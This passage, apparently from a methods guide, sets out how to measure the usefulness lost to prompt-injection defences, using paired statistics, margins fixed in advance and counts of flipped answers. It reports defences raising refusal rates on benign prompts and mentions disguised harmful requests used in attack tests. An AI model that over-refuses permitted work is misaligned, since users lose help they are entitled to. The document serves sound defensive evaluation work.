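$$A_{11}-A_{00} = \underbrace{(A_{01}-A_{00})}_{\text{input: }-6} + \underbrace{(A_{10}-A_{00})}_{\text{weights: }-1} + \underbrace{(A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00})}_{\text{interaction: }-1}$$

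Changing the question lowers the score by 6 points with the original model and 7 with the retrained one. The extra point is the interaction between the two changes. Perhaps retraining made the model slightly worse at repairing misspelt names, which matters only when the input step produces them. A developer with these results should work on the input step first.

An interaction is hard to measure precisely because it combines the noise of four scores. If changing the question flips about a tenth of the answers for each model, and the two sets of flips are unrelated, the interaction has a standard error of about 2 points with 500 questions. A one-point interaction would be indistinguishable from zero, and estimating it to within a point either way would take more than 7,000 questions.

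Some combinations are also artificial. Nobody would deploy the original model with StruQ's special tokens, which it has never seen and might handle badly. Testing that combination would help to locate a problem, but the loss of usefulness to users is still the difference in score between the original system and the complete defence.

Everything else has to stay fixed across the four runs, including the grader, the sampling settings and the number of model calls. In Bhowmik's memory study, for example, a change of model accounted for most of a loss first blamed on the defence.

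### How much of a change is noise?

A score on a sample of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.46 with 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

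Comparing a defence on and off is more precise than this suggests, because both runs use the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. If $b$ answers turn from right to wrong and $c$ turn from wrong to right, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat\delta^2\right)}$$

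Suppose that out of 500 questions, 30 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right. The score falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.41 points, so the 95% interval for the change is about −4.8 to +0.8. Someone who had only the two totals, 70% and 68%, would have to treat them as separate samples and would get a wider interval, from −7.7 to +3.7.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions, by a median factor of 2.15, than a formula that ignores the pairing. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired comparison.)

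In one example, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, under assumptions equivalent to about 11% of answers flipping. Many defence papers use far fewer, so they would often miss a loss of that size.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, and the copy of TriviaQA with almost 8,000 apparent repeats breaks that assumption. The evaluator can delete the repeats or treat each group of copies as a cluster and use a clustered standard error, which allows for related questions. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

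If the model samples its replies at random, asking each question several times also reduces noise in the score. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. But three runs of the same 500 questions don't count as 1,500 questions. Bhowmik combined the three runs of each condition by taking a majority vote on each question. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, just to reduce noise. A defence check should use the temperature that real users will get.

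### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

The interval from −4.8 to +0.8 includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report no statistically significant drop. But the interval also includes a loss of 4.5 points. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant result is expected both when two methods are equally good and when the test is too small to tell them apart. This gives careless evaluators an advantage, because a test with 50 questions will hardly ever detect a significant loss.

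It is better to decide how large a loss would be acceptable before running anything. If that margin is $m$, the defence passes when the whole interval lies above $-m$. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a 3-point margin, the defence in the example fails, because a loss of 4.8 points is plausible. It would pass with a 5-point margin, but only if the evaluator chose that margin before seeing the result.

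Now suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 questions and the same shares of answers change, so 600 turn wrong and 400 turn right. The interval shrinks to between −2.6 and −1.4 points. The drop is now clearly real and the defence passes at a 3-point margin, and a developer would want to know both.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make classification decisions, sets a 2-point margin in advance and uses it for every later comparison of accuracy. When an interval includes zero but is too wide to meet the margin, the paper reports "no difference detected" and never treats that as evidence that the two methods are equal.

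Singh gives a formula for the number of questions such a test needs. If a share $f$ of answers flips and the true change is zero,

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2$$

If 10% of answers flip, a 2-point margin requires about 1,550 questions and a 1-point margin about 6,200. If only 3% flip, the 2-point margin requires about 460. With these sample sizes, a harmless defence has an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test for losses. Singh gives 80% as the chance of passing a two-sided equivalence test, which must also rule out gains, but that chance would be only about 60%. The formula also assumes a slightly more lenient rule than the one above, based on a 90% interval instead of a 95% one.

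Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none had a margin set in advance. The audit didn't cover safety defences, but Wallace and colleagues made the same kind of claim when they called their TriviaQA result "comparable".

No single margin is correct for every use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than a round number. Developers who combine defences should also set a margin for the whole system, because five defences that each lower the score by slightly under 2 points could together lower it by nearly 10.

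### Answers that flip

In the 500-question example, 50 answers flipped although the score moved by only 2 points. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* when they compressed models to make them cheaper to run. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but more than 5% of answers often flipped, and in one case 13.6% did.

Almost as many answers improve as get worse, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two options. On MMLU, this gap was smaller when the model was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers at least about twice as often as right ones. A wrong answer that changed had at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

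This explanation depends on each question having four options. A closed-book trivia question has no list of options, so a wrong answer that changes should become right less often. On TriviaQA, Dutta and colleagues found that only 2–4% of answers flipped. They attribute this to the test being fairly easy, as their models scored around 80% on it. If a defence flips far more than 4% of trivia answers, it has probably disturbed the model or the question more than ordinary compression does, even if the score is steady.

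Some flips happen without any change to the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers on a set of harder tests flipped because small rounding errors can alter a reply. Changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. An evaluator should therefore run the undefended model twice and report how many answers flip.

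Kübler and colleagues argue that the number of flips is a poor measure of harm. Two ways of storing the model's numbers in fewer digits flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of answers. The first had no detectable effect on accuracy, while the second lowered it by 0.8 points, a clear loss with about 25,000 questions. The researchers instead test the share of flips that are losses, $b/(b+c)$, which should be close to one half if accuracy hasn't changed. In the 500-question example, 30 of the 50 flips are losses, and chance alone would produce 30 or more about 10% of the time. The result would fall below the usual 5% threshold only with 32 or more losses.

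Their argument is convincing for deciding whether accuracy fell, but an evaluator can also use flips to choose which replies to read. If most of the 30 newly wrong replies are refusals, the remedy is different than if they name the wrong musical. The 20 newly right replies are also worth reading, because the model may have already known many of those answers and now gives them in a tidier form. Replies that were wrong both times don't count as flips, but they can also have changed, for example from a wrong title to a refusal.

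Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, offers a way to detect disturbance below the level of whole answers. The study compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals, and counted how often the most probable next token changed. This rate closely matched the total variation between the two models' probabilities $p$ and $q$, averaged over tokens:

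$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence was less consistent than total variation, because the same value could correspond to very different numbers of changed tokens for different models and texts. Total variation is therefore easier to compare across papers. This result may not hold for safety training, which changes a model in a more deliberate direction than compression does.

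### Absolute and relative utility

Jia and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure how a defence affects ordinary use. Relative utility is a win rate against a reference model, and absolute utility is the average score on tasks with known answers, such as a quiz. "Relative" refers to the comparison of responses, not to a loss expressed as a percentage of the starting score.

The choice of reference model strongly affects the win rate. StruQ and SecAlign compared their models with an older OpenAI model and found similar win rates for the defended and undefended versions. Jia and colleagues instead used the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference.

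| Model | Win rate against undefended Llama 3 (%) | Seven language tasks | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3 | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 21.6 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 36.4 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

If a defence had no effect, the judge should prefer each side about half the time. Both defences had lower win rates than that, so both made responses worse. SecAlign has the better win rate but the lower score on the seven language tasks, which include grammar correction and spam detection. Perhaps its responses read better but are less often correct.

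A defended model's score also needs to be compared with the same model's score without the defence. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, and concluded from scores of 0.71 and 0.73 that the model "maintains utility". Those scores show that the model is useful, but not whether the training reduced its usefulness, because that requires scores from a version of GPT-4o mini without the training.

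### One configuration for both scores

A defence's attack success rate and its utility have to come from the same system with the same settings, because a detector's threshold affects both. With a stricter threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. A paper that took its attack results from a strict setting and its trivia score from a lenient one would report a combination of results that no single setting could produce.

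Some summary measures, such as AUC, don't reflect the threshold a detector uses. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random clean text. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven language tasks, but at the threshold it used, it flagged 89% of the clean texts as well as every attack. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on MMLU questions, so some threshold would have separated attacks from clean text completely, but at the threshold it used, it missed 69% of the attacks.

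The number of model calls is also part of the configuration. If SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt in the attack test, it should make ten in the trivia test, and the paper should report the compute used for all ten. *SoK* says the judge's instructions and the rules for parsing replies have to match too. It also treats results from hosted models as valid only for the date of the test, because providers can change a model without notice. Evaluators should therefore run the defended and undefended conditions close together in time.

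Matching the settings also helps explain a low attack success rate, because attacks can fail for the same reasons as trivia questions. In *SoK*'s tests without any defence, rewriting a harmful request to disguise it often backfired on the open models. In 20.3% of cases, a model that had given a harmful answer to the plain request did not give one to the disguised version, compared with 4.2% for the closed models. Sometimes the model couldn't understand the rewritten text. A defence that garbles every prompt can lower attack success in the same way, and a trivia test at the same settings would show the loss of usefulness.

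### What to report

The quiz should be paired with at least one longer task. *SoK* tested PrimeGuard, which judges a prompt's intent and risk before deciding how to handle it. PrimeGuard lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 4.0 points, but it lowered scores by 11.7 points on FollowBench, where each prompt sets several requirements at once. Refusals should also be tested separately. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), refusal rates under two defences were below 1% on ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but rose by 8 and 16 points on XSTest.

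A paper that presents a defence could fit the following into a page, with the full replies in a public file so that others can check them:

- a few questions exactly as the user wrote them and as the model received them
- the share of questions the defence altered and the share it blocked
- refusals, wrong answers and format failures as separate counts, with the defence on and off
- how many answers turned wrong and how many turned right, beside the number that flip when the undefended model runs twice
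- the paired change in accuracy with its 95% interval, and the loss margin chosen beforehand
- the thresholds, number of model calls and other settings, which should be the same for the attack tests
- the added cost, preferably in tokens, since prices change and a provider's rate limits can distort timings
- results on at least one long or multi-part task
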